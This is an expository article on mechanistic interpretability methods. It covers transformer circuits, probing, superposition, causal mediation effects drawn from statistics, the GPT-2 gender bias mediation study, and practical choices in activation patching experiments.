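# Locating computation inside neural networks: circuit discovery, causal mediation analysis and parameter decomposition

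## Networks, circuits and interventions: the basics

Circuit discovery is the attempt to find the small part of a trained neural network that produces a particular behaviour. It belongs to mechanistic interpretability, a branch of AI research that tries to reverse-engineer the procedures networks learn in training. Researchers change something inside the network and observe how its output changes. Causal mediation analysis, a body of statistics about causes that act through intermediate steps, lets them state precisely what such an experiment measures. A newer approach, parameter decomposition, splits the network's learned numbers, its parameters, into simple pieces.

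A small example runs through much of what follows. Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, trained a small language model and gave it the words "The princess lost". The model assigned "her" a probability of 0.586 as the next word. After "The prince lost" it assigned "his" a probability of 0.512. Something in the model must carry information about gender from "princess" to the place where the next word is due, and something must make a pronoun likely after "lost". The model contains about 67 million learned numbers. Which part of it does this? (The fullest answer that Braun and colleagues obtained has 150 pieces, and they regard it as incomplete.)

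### Inside a transformer

The model is a transformer, the design behind most current language models. A transformer works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. This model has a vocabulary of 50,277 tokens. For each token in the prompt, the model looks up a vector of 768 numbers, called the token's embedding.

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes a transformer's computation in a way that makes it easier to analyze in parts. Each token position has a residual stream, a running sum that begins as the token's embedding. Each layer takes its input from the stream by multiplying it by a matrix, then adds its result back to the stream. Because layers only add to the stream, the fourth layer can use what the first contributed unless a layer in between cancels it.

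The princess model has four layers, and each consists of an attention layer followed by an MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer. The attention layer contains six attention heads working in parallel. Heads are the only parts that move information between positions. Write $x_i$ for the residual stream at position $i$. Leaving aside some scaling and the treatment of word order, a head does the following:

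1. It computes a query $q_i = W_Q x_i$ for the current position and a key $k_j = W_K x_j$ for that position and each earlier one. The dot product of query and key is a score for how much position $j$ matters to position $i$. A function called softmax turns the scores into positive fractions $A_{ij}$ that add up to one.
2. It computes a value $v_j = W_V x_j$ for each position and mixes the values in those proportions: $r_i = \sum_j A_{ij} v_j$.
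3. It multiplies the mixture by an output matrix and adds $W_O r_i$ to the stream at position $i$.

Queries and keys determine where a head takes information from, and values and outputs determine what information it moves. Elhage and colleagues stress that these jobs are separable. When the current position is "lost", a head that gives "princess" a large fraction of its attention could bring gender information forward, but only if its value and output matrices preserve gender.

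An MLP layer works on one position at a time. It expands the 768 numbers of the stream to 3,072, passes each through a fixed nonlinear function, and uses a matrix to reduce the results to 768. The 3,072 intermediate numbers are its neurons. After the last layer, an unembedding matrix converts the stream into one score, called a logit, for each vocabulary token. Another softmax converts the logits into probabilities.

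The weights are the entries of the network's matrices. Training sets them, and afterwards they are the same for the princess and prince prompts. The activations are all the values the network computes from a prompt, including streams, queries, attention fractions and neuron values, and they differ from one prompt to the next. Apart from the embedding, most of the princess model's weights are in 24 matrices, six per layer, with about 28 million entries in total.

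### Graphs and circuits

To find which part of a network does something, researchers first divide the network into parts by representing it as a computational graph. The nodes are steps in the computation, and an edge runs from one node to another when the first node's result feeds into the second. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023) point out in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* that researchers must choose how detailed to make the graph. A node can be a whole attention head or MLP layer, a head's queries alone, a single neuron, or a head at one token position. A "unit" is whatever kind of node the researcher has chosen.

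A coarse graph of the princess model has 30 nodes: the embedding, 24 heads, four MLP layers and the output. It has 375 edges, because every node adds its result to the residual stream and so feeds every later layer directly, not just the next one. Conmy and colleagues' graph of GPT-2 Small, a 2019 OpenAI model with twelve layers of twelve heads, had about 32,000 edges.

A circuit is a subset of a network's nodes and edges that is responsible for a behaviour. The best-known example is in *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022). GPT-2 Small completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary", and Wang and colleagues attributed most of this ability to a circuit of 26 attention heads. If each head is counted separately at each token position, the circuit contains 1.1% of the total.

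Wang and colleagues define "responsible" by experiment. They ablate every node outside the circuit, which means removing its contribution, and check whether what remains still favours "Mary". They ablated each node by replacing its activation with its average over similar sentences that mention three unrelated names. Under this definition, a circuit depends on the choice of behaviour, graph and ablation method. Wang and colleagues also left the MLP layers running throughout, so their circuit is a claim only about which heads matter. The model needs more than these heads, and it could no longer do the task when the researchers removed all the MLP layers after the first.

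### Information that a network holds but does not use

Researchers can also look for a computation by looking for the information it would need, which takes less effort than ablation experiments. A probe is a small classifier that a researcher trains to predict some property of the input, such as the gender of the subject, from a unit's activations. If the probe succeeds, the information is present, but it may play no part in the output. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, mentions, for example, that the information may be left over from earlier processing. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024) therefore classes probing as correlational and reserves "causal" for methods that intervene by setting part of the model or its input to a value it would not otherwise have had.

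In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained models to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only sentence pairs whose main verbs were in the past tense. Because tense never varied, it could not help with the task. Probes still recovered the tense of new sentences with roughly 80% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. For one architecture, accuracy was 82.8%, compared with 82.9% when the same architecture was trained on mixed tenses. Much of the information seems to have come from the ready-made word vectors that the models started with. In a related comparison, starting with random vectors instead cut accuracy on tense from 82.5% to 61.4%.

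A more direct test is to delete the information and see whether anything breaks. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, did this with BERT, a Google language model. They trained a linear probe, removed the directions it relied on from the activations, and repeated this until new probes did hardly better than always guessing the commonest answer. Two of their properties make a striking pair:

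| Property | Probe accuracy | Word prediction before | After deleting the property | After deleting as many random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coarse part of speech | 92.3% | 94.1% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 94.0% | 94.3% | 93.9% |

Probes could detect both properties well, but only one of them mattered to the prediction. However, the input in these runs included the word BERT was predicting, which is why accuracy starts so high. When Elazar and colleagues hid the word, deleting the information about phrase endings lowered accuracy by about 1.5 percentage points. They also deleted it just before the prediction step, so earlier layers may well have used it already.

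The same gap appears in newer and larger models. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, studied a probe for truth in Google's Gemma-2-9B-Instruct while the model was instructed to answer factual questions wrongly. They broke the activations into learned features and ranked these twice, once by their weight in the probe and once by how sensitive the model's answer was to them. The two top-100 lists shared 12 features. Ablating features that were on both lists flipped the model's answer on 13% to 27% of statements, depending on how many were removed. Ablating features that ranked high only for the probe flipped 6%, and ablating random ones flipped 1%. When they chose the features on half the data and tested on the other half, the contrast persisted but shrank to 12% against 8.5%.

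An intervention that has no effect can also mislead. *Lagged Coupling* (Xun, 2026) examined Pythia, a family of models with public snapshots from throughout training. Probes could read the target property almost perfectly from the earliest snapshot tested. But in 43 of 48 combinations of model size and snapshot, pushing the activations along the probe's direction had no more effect than pushing them in random directions. This is evidence against assuming that a good direction for reading a property is also a good one for steering. It does not show that the models ignored the property, because Xun changed one site along one direction, and a network could use the same information along a different direction or at several sites at once.

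### Superposition

Single neurons are often poor targets for interventions because many are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. The essay *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* mentions neurons in vision models that fire on both "poetry" and "dice".

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) demonstrated one cause in *Toy Models of Superposition*. They describe a network as representing each feature, or property of its input, by a direction in the space of activations. In one experiment, they trained a tiny network to compress five features into two dimensions and then recover them. When all the features were usually present, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each feature was rarely present, the network stored more than two by letting their directions overlap. Representing more features than there are dimensions is called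 superposition.

Two neurons can represent five features as arrows of length one, evenly spaced around a circle in a plane whose axes are the two neurons' activations. The reading for each feature is how far the current activation extends along that feature's arrow.

| Feature | Arrow (neuron 1, neuron 2) | Reading when only A is present | Reading when A and C are present |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1.00, 0.00) | 1.00 | 0.19 |
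| B | (0.31, 0.95) | 0.31 | 0.62 |
| C | (−0.81, 0.59) | −0.81 | 0.19 |
| D | (−0.81, −0.59) | −0.81 | −0.50 |
| E | (0.31, −0.95) | 0.31 | −0.50 |

When only A is present, B and E show faint false readings, which a network can suppress by ignoring anything below about 0.31. When A and C are both present, the strongest reading belongs to B, which is absent. Elhage and colleagues call such errors interference. If features seldom occur together, the errors are rare and the extra capacity is worth having.

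The first neuron in the sketch goes up for A, B and E and down for C and D, so it is polysemantic. Neurons can also be polysemantic without superposition. Two features at right angles to each other, but turned 45 degrees from the axes, would each involve both neurons without overlapping, and a change of axes would separate them. Under superposition, no two axes can separate all the features, so researchers have to learn a larger set of directions from data. In both cases, ablating a single neuron disturbs several features at once.

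### Gradients, rank-one matrices and KL divergence

A gradient gives, for each of many numbers inside a network, the rate at which some output would change if that number changed very slightly. One backward pass through the network computes all these rates, so gradients can estimate the effects of many separate interventions with much less computation, but the estimates are reliable only for small changes.

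A rank-one matrix is the outer product $uv^\top$ of two vectors. It maps an input $x$ to $(v \cdot x)\,u$, which is $u$ scaled by how much of $x$ lies along $v$. This is about the simplest thing a weight matrix can do, and every matrix is a sum of rank-one matrices.

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution $Q$ is from a reference distribution $P$:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_t P(t) \log \frac{P(t)}{Q(t)}$$

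Here $t$ runs over the possible next tokens. $P$ usually comes from the intact network and $Q$ from the altered one. The value is zero when $P$ and $Q$ are identical. In the BERT experiments above, deleting phrase endings produced a divergence of 0.01, while deleting coarse parts of speech produced a divergence of 3.21.

### Activations and weights

Researchers can look in either the activations or the weights for whatever turns "princess" into "her". With activations, a researcher can replace a head's output at "lost" with its output from the prince prompt and see whether "her" becomes less likely. Most circuit discovery works like this, and its findings are about the prompts the researcher ran. The weights, by contrast, are the same on every prompt. Goodfire's *Paper Summary*, a short account of the princess study from the company where Braun and colleagues did the work, compares activations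 to a model's "thoughts" and weights to its "neural code".

Braun and colleagues prefer to study the network's weights for a practical reason. Several popular methods explain activations by fitting simpler functions to them, and those functions have a different form from the network's own matrices. That makes it hard to work out which weights to edit to change a behaviour, or to predict what the network will do on unfamiliar text.

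Weights are also hard to decompose, because a matrix has no obvious divisions between its parts. The method in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) splits each matrix into rank-one matrices and allows more of them than the matrix's rank, so many different splits are possible unless further requirements are added. Superposition affects weights too. In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) call the resulting problem "interference weights" and consider it a central obstacle to moving from explanations of single prompts to an account of the whole network. The weights also hold everything the model can do, nearly all of it irrelevant to any one prompt, so a researcher who starts from them still has to intervene on the network to find out which pieces matter for that prompt.

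## Measuring how much of an effect passes through one part

Changing "princess" to "prince" in the small model's prompt makes "her" less likely and "his" more likely. A researcher may want to know how much of this effect passes through one particular attention head. Statisticians have faced the same problem in medicine. In *Direct and Indirect Effects*, Pearl (2001) gives the example of a drug that causes headaches. Patients with headaches take aspirin, which may have its own effect on the disease. A trial comparing treated with untreated patients measures the drug's total effect, including any effect through aspirin, so researchers can't tell from the trial alone whether the drug would work as well if the manufacturer eliminated the headaches.

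### Total, direct and indirect effects

The variable $x$ is 1 for the clean prompt, which produces the behaviour ("The princess lost"), and 0 for the corrupted prompt, altered so that it does not ("The prince lost"). Statisticians call the switch from 0 to 1 the treatment. The mediator is the unit under study, such as one head's output at "lost", and $M(x)$ is the value it takes on prompt $x$. The outcome is a metric computed from the model's predictions, such as the logit of "her" minus the logit of "his". $Y(x,m)$ is the outcome when the model runs on prompt $x$ with the unit set to $m$. Statisticians call this a potential outcome, because it has a definite value even if the unit never takes the value $m$ on prompt $x$ without intervention.

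| Effect | Definition | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Total | $Y(1,M(1)) - Y(0,M(0))$ | The prompt, and the unit along with it |
| Natural direct | $Y(1,M(0)) - Y(0,M(0))$ | The prompt, while the unit keeps its value from the corrupted prompt |
| Natural indirect | $Y(0,M(1)) - Y(0,M(0))$ | Only the unit, which takes its value from the clean prompt |
| Controlled direct | $Y(1,m) - Y(0,m)$ | The prompt, while the unit stays at a value $m$ that the researcher picked |

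With many patients or many prompts, researchers average each quantity over all of them.

The controlled direct effect is the oldest of the three partial effects. The survey *Causal Etiology of the Research of James M. Robins* (2015) traces it to a 1986 paper. The table's second row shows what Robins and Greenland (1992), in *Identifiability and exchangeability for direct and indirect effects*, called the "pure direct effect". Pearl renamed it the "natural" direct effect and defined the indirect effect in the form shown here.

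"Natural" means that each individual's own behaviour sets the level at which the mediator is held. Pearl describes a patient who takes aspirin only when treated with a drug, and for whom the drug works only in combination with aspirin. The drug's natural direct effect on this patient is zero, because the patient takes no aspirin when untreated and the drug does nothing without it. The controlled direct effect is not zero if the researcher fixes aspirin at some positive dose. Indirect effects have no controlled version, because holding the mediator constant cannot stop the treatment from acting directly.

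In a network, the direct effect covers every route from input to output that avoids the chosen unit. If the unit is one of the princess model's 24 heads, the direct effect includes any effect that passes through the other 23 heads and the MLP layers but not through that head. A large direct effect therefore does not imply a short route.

### When direct and indirect effects do not add up

Suppose that a unit's activation is $m$, and that $a$ stands for everything else in the network that responds to the prompt. Both are 0 on the corrupted prompt and 1 on the clean prompt, and the output is

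$$y = 2a + 3m + 4am.$$

The researcher can get all the necessary numbers from four runs. Two of them use activation patching, which means replacing $m$ with its value from the other prompt.

| Run | $a$ | $m$ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrupted | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Clean | 1 | 1 | 9 |
| Clean, with $m$ from the corrupted run | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Corrupted, with $m$ from the clean run | 0 | 1 | 3 |

The total effect is 9, the natural direct effect is 2 and the natural indirect effect is 3. The remaining 4 comes from the interaction term $4am$, which contributes only when $a$ and $m$ are both present, so the measured importance of $m$ depends on which run the experiment starts from. Adding $m$ to the corrupted run raises the output by 3, a third of the total effect, while removing it from the clean run lowers the output by 7, more than three quarters. Both measurements are correct, which is one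 reason to patch in both directions.

Pearl proved that, in general, the total effect equals the direct effect of switching from corrupted to clean, minus the indirect effect of switching back. Here the indirect effect of switching back is −7, so the total effect is $2-(-7)=9$. In a linear system, switching back simply reverses the sign of the indirect effect, so the total effect is also the sum of the direct and indirect effects of switching from corrupted to clean. This sum is not guaranteed to hold in nonlinear systems.

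Statisticians also use "natural indirect effect" for the 7. *Insights into the "cross-world" independence assumption of causal mediation analysis* (Andrews and Didelez, 2020) and *Causal Mediation Analysis with High-Dimensional Surrogates* (Yadav, Bo and colleagues, 2026) both define it as $Y(1,M(1)) - Y(1,M(0))$, which Robins and Greenland had called the total indirect effect. Under this definition, the direct and indirect effects always sum to the total effect, because the indirect effect includes the interaction. To interpret a claim that a unit "mediates 78%" of an effect, a reader needs to know which definition was used.

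Another option is to report the interaction separately. The statistician Tyler VanderWeele divided the total effect into four pieces, whose formulas appear in *Decomposition of the total effect for two mediators*. With the mediator's reference level at 0, the example yields these values:

- 2 for the controlled direct effect, which involves neither mediation nor interaction;
- 0 for interaction that does not require the mediator to change;
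- 4 for interaction that does require it to change;
- 3 for mediation alone.

Moving the reference level to 1 changes the first two numbers to 6 and −4 but leaves the 4 and the 3 unchanged. The direct part of the breakdown therefore depends on an arbitrary choice, but the amount that requires both a change in $m$ and the presence of $a$ does not.

Interaction can even account for the whole effect. *Simpson's Paradox in COVID-19 Case Fatality Rates* repeats an example from Pearl and Mackenzie in which a drug activates proteins in the body and then works with them to attack a disease. Neither the drug nor the activated proteins work alone, so the direct and indirect effects are both zero, yet the patient recovers. A researcher who only added single units to a corrupted run would miss every unit in such an arrangement.

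### Statistical assumptions in a network

In medicine, $Y(1,M(0))$ is the outcome for a treated patient who takes only as much aspirin as they would have taken untreated. It is difficult to measure because nobody can observe both the patient's untreated aspirin use and the drug's effect on that patient at the same moment. Robins and Greenland showed that randomizing the treatment is not enough to separate the drug's direct effect from its effect through aspirin, even if each patient goes through both conditions. In the numerical example, the two unpatched runs can't separate the effects either, because the formulas $y=9a$ and $y=9m$ fit their outputs of 0 and 9 as well as the true formula does.

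Statisticians therefore estimate the missing average from separate groups. Leaving out background characteristics such as age, Pearl's mediation formula is

$$E[Y(1,M(0))] = \sum_m E[Y \mid X=1, M=m]\; P(M=m \mid X=0).$$

It takes the average outcome of treated people at each level of the mediator and weights it by how common that level is among untreated people. The result is correct only under several assumptions, which *Semiparametric causal mediation analysis with high-dimensional mediators* (Zhao, Ping and colleagues, 2026) lists for a study of whether brain shrinkage mediates the effect of an Alzheimer's drug on cognition. Full access to a deterministic network changes the status of each assumption.

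Consistency requires the observed outcome of a person who had treatment $x$ and mediator level $m$ to equal $Y(x,m)$. *Clarifying causal mediation analysis* (2020) adds a version for mixed conditions, which requires that if the mediator would have been $m$ without treatment, imposing that natural value has the same result as imposing $m$. A network satisfies both, because a number has the same effect whether the network computed it or a researcher wrote it in. The researcher can check the patching code by patching a run with its own activations, which should change nothing. The outcome has to be the model's probabilities or logits, since a randomly sampled word could vary between identical runs.

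Positivity requires that every mediator level found among untreated people also have some chance of occurring among treated people. Otherwise the formula would average over an empty group. A deterministic network violates this condition. A head produces only one output on the princess prompt, so if its output on the prince prompt is different, that value has zero probability on the princess prompt. The researcher can still compute the effect by writing the value in, but the violation creates a problem of interpretation, discussed below.

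The third assumption is that no unmeasured factor confounds the treatment, the mediator and the outcome. Sicker patients might take more aspirin and also recover less often, which would make aspirin look harmful. In a network the researcher chooses the prompt, so no hidden factor influences which prompt the model receives. Earlier units often influence both the mediator and the output, but overwriting the mediator removes their influence on it. A harder problem arises in medicine when the treatment itself affects a factor that then affects both mediator and outcome. Andrews and Didelez explain that natural effects then generally cannot be recovered from data without further modelling assumptions, even if the researcher has measured the factor. Transformers contain many such factors, since the output of a first-layer head can reach both a third-layer head and the final prediction, but a researcher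 can still measure the effects by running the patched network.

Cross-world independence is the most controversial of the assumptions. It requires that, among people with the same background characteristics, the outcome a person would have if treated, with the mediator fixed at some level, is independent of the mediator level that person would have if untreated. To illustrate a violation, Andrews and Didelez use knee replacement, where walking speed mediates the effect of surgery on quality of life, and imagine a genetic marker that slows walking in people who keep their natural knee. Surgery removes the marker's effect on walking, but the marker also worsens scarring, which lowers quality of life. People who would have walked slowly without surgery therefore benefit less from it, and a check for ordinary confounding would not reveal the link.

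*A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) observes that no physical experiment can ensure cross-world independence. According to Andrews and Didelez, checking it would take a trial in which each person experiences one condition, returns exactly to their original state and then experiences the other. This is easy with a network, because running it doesn't change its weights. The researcher can also impose the mediator value from one condition during the other, a step that such a trial would lack. This gives $Y(1,M(0))$ for each prompt, so cross-world independence need not hold.

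The remaining assumptions concern what the measured effect means more than how to estimate it. The researcher has to choose a mediator, and the result applies only to that unit at the patched positions. Different choices, such as a neuron or a learned direction, define different effects.

The researcher also has to choose which prompts to contrast. Comparing "princess" with "prince" can show how the model selects "her" over "his", but not why it expects a pronoun after "lost", because a unit that does the same thing on both prompts has an indirect effect of exactly zero. "Changing the gender" is also too loose a description of the treatment, because replacing "princess" with "king" would change both gender and rank.

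The contrast is less clear when the substitute value does not come from a second prompt. Mueller and colleagues define the indirect effect more broadly than Pearl, as the change in a metric when a researcher sets the mediator to another value, which may be an average over many inputs or zero. Suppose that in the example $m$ had been 0.5 on the corrupted prompt. Replacing the clean value with 0.5 would lower the metric by 3.5, while replacing it with zero would still lower it by 7. Only the drop of 3.5 is due to the difference between the two prompts, since the drop of 7 measures how much the output depends on the unit being on at all.

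Finally, patching can put the network into a state that no real input produces. For medical studies, *Causal Etiology of the Research of James M. Robins* argues that an analyst must be able to describe a well-defined intervention on the mediator, and in some contexts there is none. In a network the intervention is always well defined, because it just replaces some numbers with others, but it may still reveal little about normal operation. If $a$ and $m$ always rise and fall together on real text, networks that compute $9a$, $9m$ and $2a+3m+4am$ behave identically on all of it. Patching correctly distinguishes the three formulas by testing combinations of $a$ and $m$ that never occur there. It is a further assumption that the distinction matters for explaining the model's behaviour, and this is more plausible when $a$ and $m$ vary separately on some natural prompts.

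### Gender bias in GPT-2

*Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2020) introduced mediation analysis to the study of language models. Mueller and colleagues credit this paper with popularizing causal interpretability, after a few earlier experiments in which researchers switched neurons on or off.

Vig and colleagues gave GPT-2 prompts such as "The nurse said that" and measured bias by dividing the probability of the pronoun that goes against the stereotype by the probability of the one that fits it. GPT-2 gave "he" a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4% after this prompt, a ratio of 0.14. Replacing "nurse" with "man" raised the ratio to 13.1. They expressed every effect as a proportional change from the original ratio, so the total effect here was about 93.

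They built 2,873 such prompts from 17 sentence templates and 169 professions. The average total effect was 112 in GPT-2 Small and 225 in the largest version, which has 1.6 billion parameters. It was only 0.12 in a copy of GPT-2 Small with random weights, so training had produced the effect. The mediators in this experiment were neurons at the position of the profession word. In GPT-2 Small, patching 4% of them matched the effect of patching them all, and more than half of this 4% came from the embedding and the first layer. Their location is less informative than it may seem, because the prompts differ only in the profession word, and replacing that word's whole embedding amounts to changing the prompt.

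The task for attention heads was harder. A typical prompt read "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she", with the candidate continuations "was caring", which fits a stereotyped nurse, and "was screaming", which fits the farmer. The treatment changed "she" to "he". Vig and colleagues patched each head's attention fractions but not its values, so any gender information that a head moved in its values counted towards the direct effect.

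The total effects on this task were much smaller, at 0.25 in GPT-2 Small and 1.05 in the largest model. These figures exclude prompts with a negative effect and the quarter of the remaining prompts with the smallest effects. Without this filtering, the effects were 0.12 and 0.66.

The indirect effects were concentrated in a few heads in the middle layers. Vig and colleagues built a group of heads by repeatedly adding the one that most increased the group's joint effect. Ten heads matched the effect of patching all 144, and the first six came from layers 4 and 5. On one prompt, one strong head attended to the stereotypical candidate, another to the words just after it, and a third to the other candidate. Many of the remaining 134 heads reduced the effect when patched, so the total that the ten heads matched is a net effect.

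The study also found that the effects of separate heads nearly add up. In every GPT-2 model tested, patching all heads together had an effect within about 11% of the sum of their separate effects. Direct and indirect effects also summed approximately to the total, which Vig and colleagues considered surprising in such a nonlinear system. They proved that the sum is exact if inserting the mediator's new value into the original run raises the measured output as much as removing it from the altered run lowers it. The numerical example above fails this condition because the two changes are 3 and 7. In GPT-2 Small, a line fitted to the two changes for every head and prompt had a slope of 1.04 and explained 78% of the variation.

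In GPT-2 Small, by contrast, the separate effects of the neurons summed to 4.0, while their joint effect was 112.3. Vig and colleagues conclude that neurons reinforce one another, but some of the gap may be due to the metric, because interaction depends partly on the scale used to measure the output. If two neurons each triple a ratio independently, each has a proportional effect of 2, but together they multiply the ratio by nine and have an effect of 8. Measured by the logarithm of the ratio, the same two neurons would not interact.

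Vig and colleagues repeated some of their analyses with three other metrics and found broadly the same patterns, although the effects were less concentrated in absolute terms. The main findings also held in two other models that predict text from left to right. In BERT and its relatives, which fill in hidden words, the results varied with how the continuations were scored. Rocchetti and Ferrara point out in a later review, *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2024), that metrics like these have no absolute scale. They can rank units within an experiment, but a model with a larger value is not necessarily more biased than one with a smaller value.

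Researchers soon applied the method to other behaviours. Rocchetti and Ferrara describe a study of verb agreement, in which researchers switched a noun between singular and plural, and a study of arithmetic. In the arithmetic study, the largest indirect effects appeared in early MLP layers at the numbers, then in middle attention layers at the end of the prompt, and finally in late MLP layers at the last token. This sequence suggests a route through the model, but measuring each unit's indirect effect separately cannot show that one unit passes its result to the next.

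### Effects along a path

A path-specific effect is the influence that travels along chosen connections. Suppose the output of a head $h$ feeds both a later head $k$ and the final prediction. Patching $h$ measures the combined effect of both routes. To isolate the route through $k$, a researcher must give $k$ the patched output of $h$ while the final prediction still receives the original output directly from $h$.

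Pearl defined the effect in exactly this way. The researcher picks a set of edges and recomputes the network in order. Each node receives updated values along the chosen edges, and along all other edges it receives the values from the reference run. For the route from the input through $h$ and $k$ to the output, the steps are:

1. Run the corrupted prompt and store every activation.
2. Compute $h$ from the clean prompt.
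3. Compute $k$ from the new $h$, with all its other inputs from the corrupted run.
4. Compute the output from the new $k$, with all its other inputs, including $h$, from the corrupted run.

The difference between this output and the corrupted run's output is the path-specific effect.

A small linear network illustrates how this differs from patching whole units. Let the input $x$ go from 0 to 1, with $h=x$, $k=2h+x$ and $y=h+2k$. The total effect is 7, of which 1 passes through $h$ alone, 2 through $k$ alone and 4 through $h$ and then $k$. Patching $h$ has an indirect effect of 5, and patching $k$ has an indirect effect of 6. These add up to 11, although the network contains no interaction, because the 4 that passes through both units is counted twice. The indirect effects of units that lie one after another therefore can't be treated as portions of the total effect.

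Path-specific effects are even harder to estimate from medical data than direct and indirect effects. Pearl notes that the effect through two successive mediators cannot in general be recovered from data, even when no hidden factor confounds the variables. In a neural network, researchers can compute path-specific effects directly. This is fairly simple in a transformer, because each layer takes as input the sum of earlier contributions, and a researcher can change one contribution in the input to one later layer while leaving it unchanged in the input to the others.

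Interaction between routes still makes it hard to divide the total effect among them. *Causal Mediation Analysis with Multiple Mediators* considers two mediators, the first of which can affect the second, so there are four routes from treatment to outcome. To measure one route, the researcher must hold each of the other three at its untreated or treated setting, which gives each route eight possible effects. If the other routes are always untreated, the four effects need not sum to the total, so dividing each by the total does not give true proportions. They do sum to the total if the researcher switches the routes on one at a time and leaves each on while measuring the next, but this method counts an interaction as part of the effect of whichever interacting route is switched on last.

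## Setting up a patching experiment

A patching experiment sets one unit to the value it has on another prompt and measures how the output changes. The researcher has to choose the prompts, the replacement value, the run to start from, the metric and how much to patch at once. Zhang and Nanda (2023) found in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* that different reasonable choices can lead to different conclusions about which units matter.

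### The procedure

The name-completion task shows the usual steps:

1. Choose two prompts with the same number of tokens. The clean prompt is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which GPT-2 Small completes with "Mary". The corrupted prompt changes the second "John" to "Mary", so the right answer becomes "John".
2. Run the model on the clean prompt and store its activations.
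3. Run it on the corrupted prompt and record the output.
4. Run the corrupted prompt again, overwrite one unit's activation with its clean value, and let everything downstream recompute.
5. Read the metric in all three runs. With $L$ for the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John", the normalised score is

$$s = \frac{L_{\text{patched}} - L_{\text{corrupted}}}{L_{\text{clean}} - L_{\text{corrupted}}}.$$

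6. Repeat for every unit of interest, and average over many prompt pairs.

A score of 0 means the patch changed nothing, and 1 means it fully restored the clean result. The numbers below are invented for illustration and assume that all other tokens together weigh as much as one token with a logit of 14.

| Run | "Mary" logit | "John" logit | $L$ | Score | Probability of "Mary" | KL divergence from clean run |
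|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 16 | 13 | 3 | 1 | 84% | 0 |
| Corrupted | 13 | 16 | −3 | 0 | 4% | 2.41 |
| Corrupted, with clean head A | 13.5 | 15 | −1.5 | 0.25 | 14% | 1.32 |
| Corrupted, with clean head B | 12 | 12 | 0 | 0.50 | 11% | 1.49 |

Zhang and Nanda patched each of GPT-2 Small's 144 heads in this way on 500 prompts. They counted a head as detected if its average effect was at least two standard deviations from the mean over all heads.

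Two checks can catch coding errors. Activations at each position depend only on the current and earlier tokens, so those before the first changed token are identical in both runs, and patching them must have no effect. Patching the whole residual stream at the last position after the last layer must give a score of exactly 1.

### Choosing the prompt pair

Patching can only find units that respond to the difference between the prompts. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, list several ways to corrupt a name-completion prompt. Applied to the example, they isolate different things:

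| Names in the corrupted prompt | What changes |
|---|---|
| Mary and John … Mary | The answer, and its position in the sentence |
| John and Mary … Mary | The answer, but not its position |
| Alice and Bob … Bob | The names, but not the pattern |
| Mary and John … Alice | The pattern, since no name is repeated |

This choice can affect which heads researchers find. When Zhang and Nanda changed the second "John" and measured logit differences, they detected only one of the circuit's three "name mover" heads, which copy the name they attend to into the prediction, but three of the four "S-inhibition" heads, which influence where the name movers attend. When they instead replaced the first two names with unrelated ones, they detected all three name movers but no S-inhibition heads.

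The same issue arises with multiple-choice questions, for which *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026) uses one kind of corrupted prompt that changes the correct answer's symbol and another that changes its content. Rocchetti and Ferrara point out that prompts for left-to-right models must also put the answer last. A prompt like "[blank] dream is to become a doctor" must therefore be reworded, which may change the size of the effects.

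Heimersheim and Nanda recommend exploring with prompts that differ only slightly, because small differences narrow down what each unit tracks. To confirm a proposed circuit, they recommend a wide range of prompts that together vary everything the circuit is supposed to handle.

### Choosing the replacement value

If no suitable second prompt exists, a researcher can replace an activation with zero, its average over many prompts, its value on a randomly chosen prompt (resampling), or a noisy version of itself. Zero is the easiest choice but is arbitrary for most units. Resampling has the advantage of using a value that the unit produces on some input, and *The Hydra Effect* (2023) calls resampling probably the most principled of these options.

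Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, explain how replacing a unit's value can mislead. The replacement deletes information about the prompt, and the researcher wants to measure the effect of that deletion. But it may also insert false information, which Li and Janson call spoofing, by making later layers treat the prompt as a different one or by putting them in a state that never arose in training. To reduce spoofing, they search for the constant value that damages the model's predictions least. Any constant deletes everything the unit conveys about the prompt, so they attribute any damage beyond this minimum to spoofing.

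They compared the methods on heads and MLP layers in the name-completion task:

| Replacement | Agreement with matched-prompt ranking | Optimal-constant damage as share of this method's damage (median) |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.590 | 11.1% |
| Average | 0.825 | 33.0% |
| Resampling | 0.828 | 17.7% |
| Optimal constant | 0.907 | 100% |
| Matched prompt | 1 | 88.9% |

For a typical unit, about nine tenths of the damage from zeroing came from using zero as the replacement value. Resampling also did badly, even though its values are real activations, presumably because a value from an unrelated prompt can conflict with the rest of the current one. These results support the common advice to use matched prompts where possible. The optimal constant is a good alternative for tasks without natural pairs, but it requires a separate optimization for each unit. It also measures how much the model relies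 on any information from the unit, whereas a matched prompt preserves the information the two prompts share and tests only the effect of what differs.

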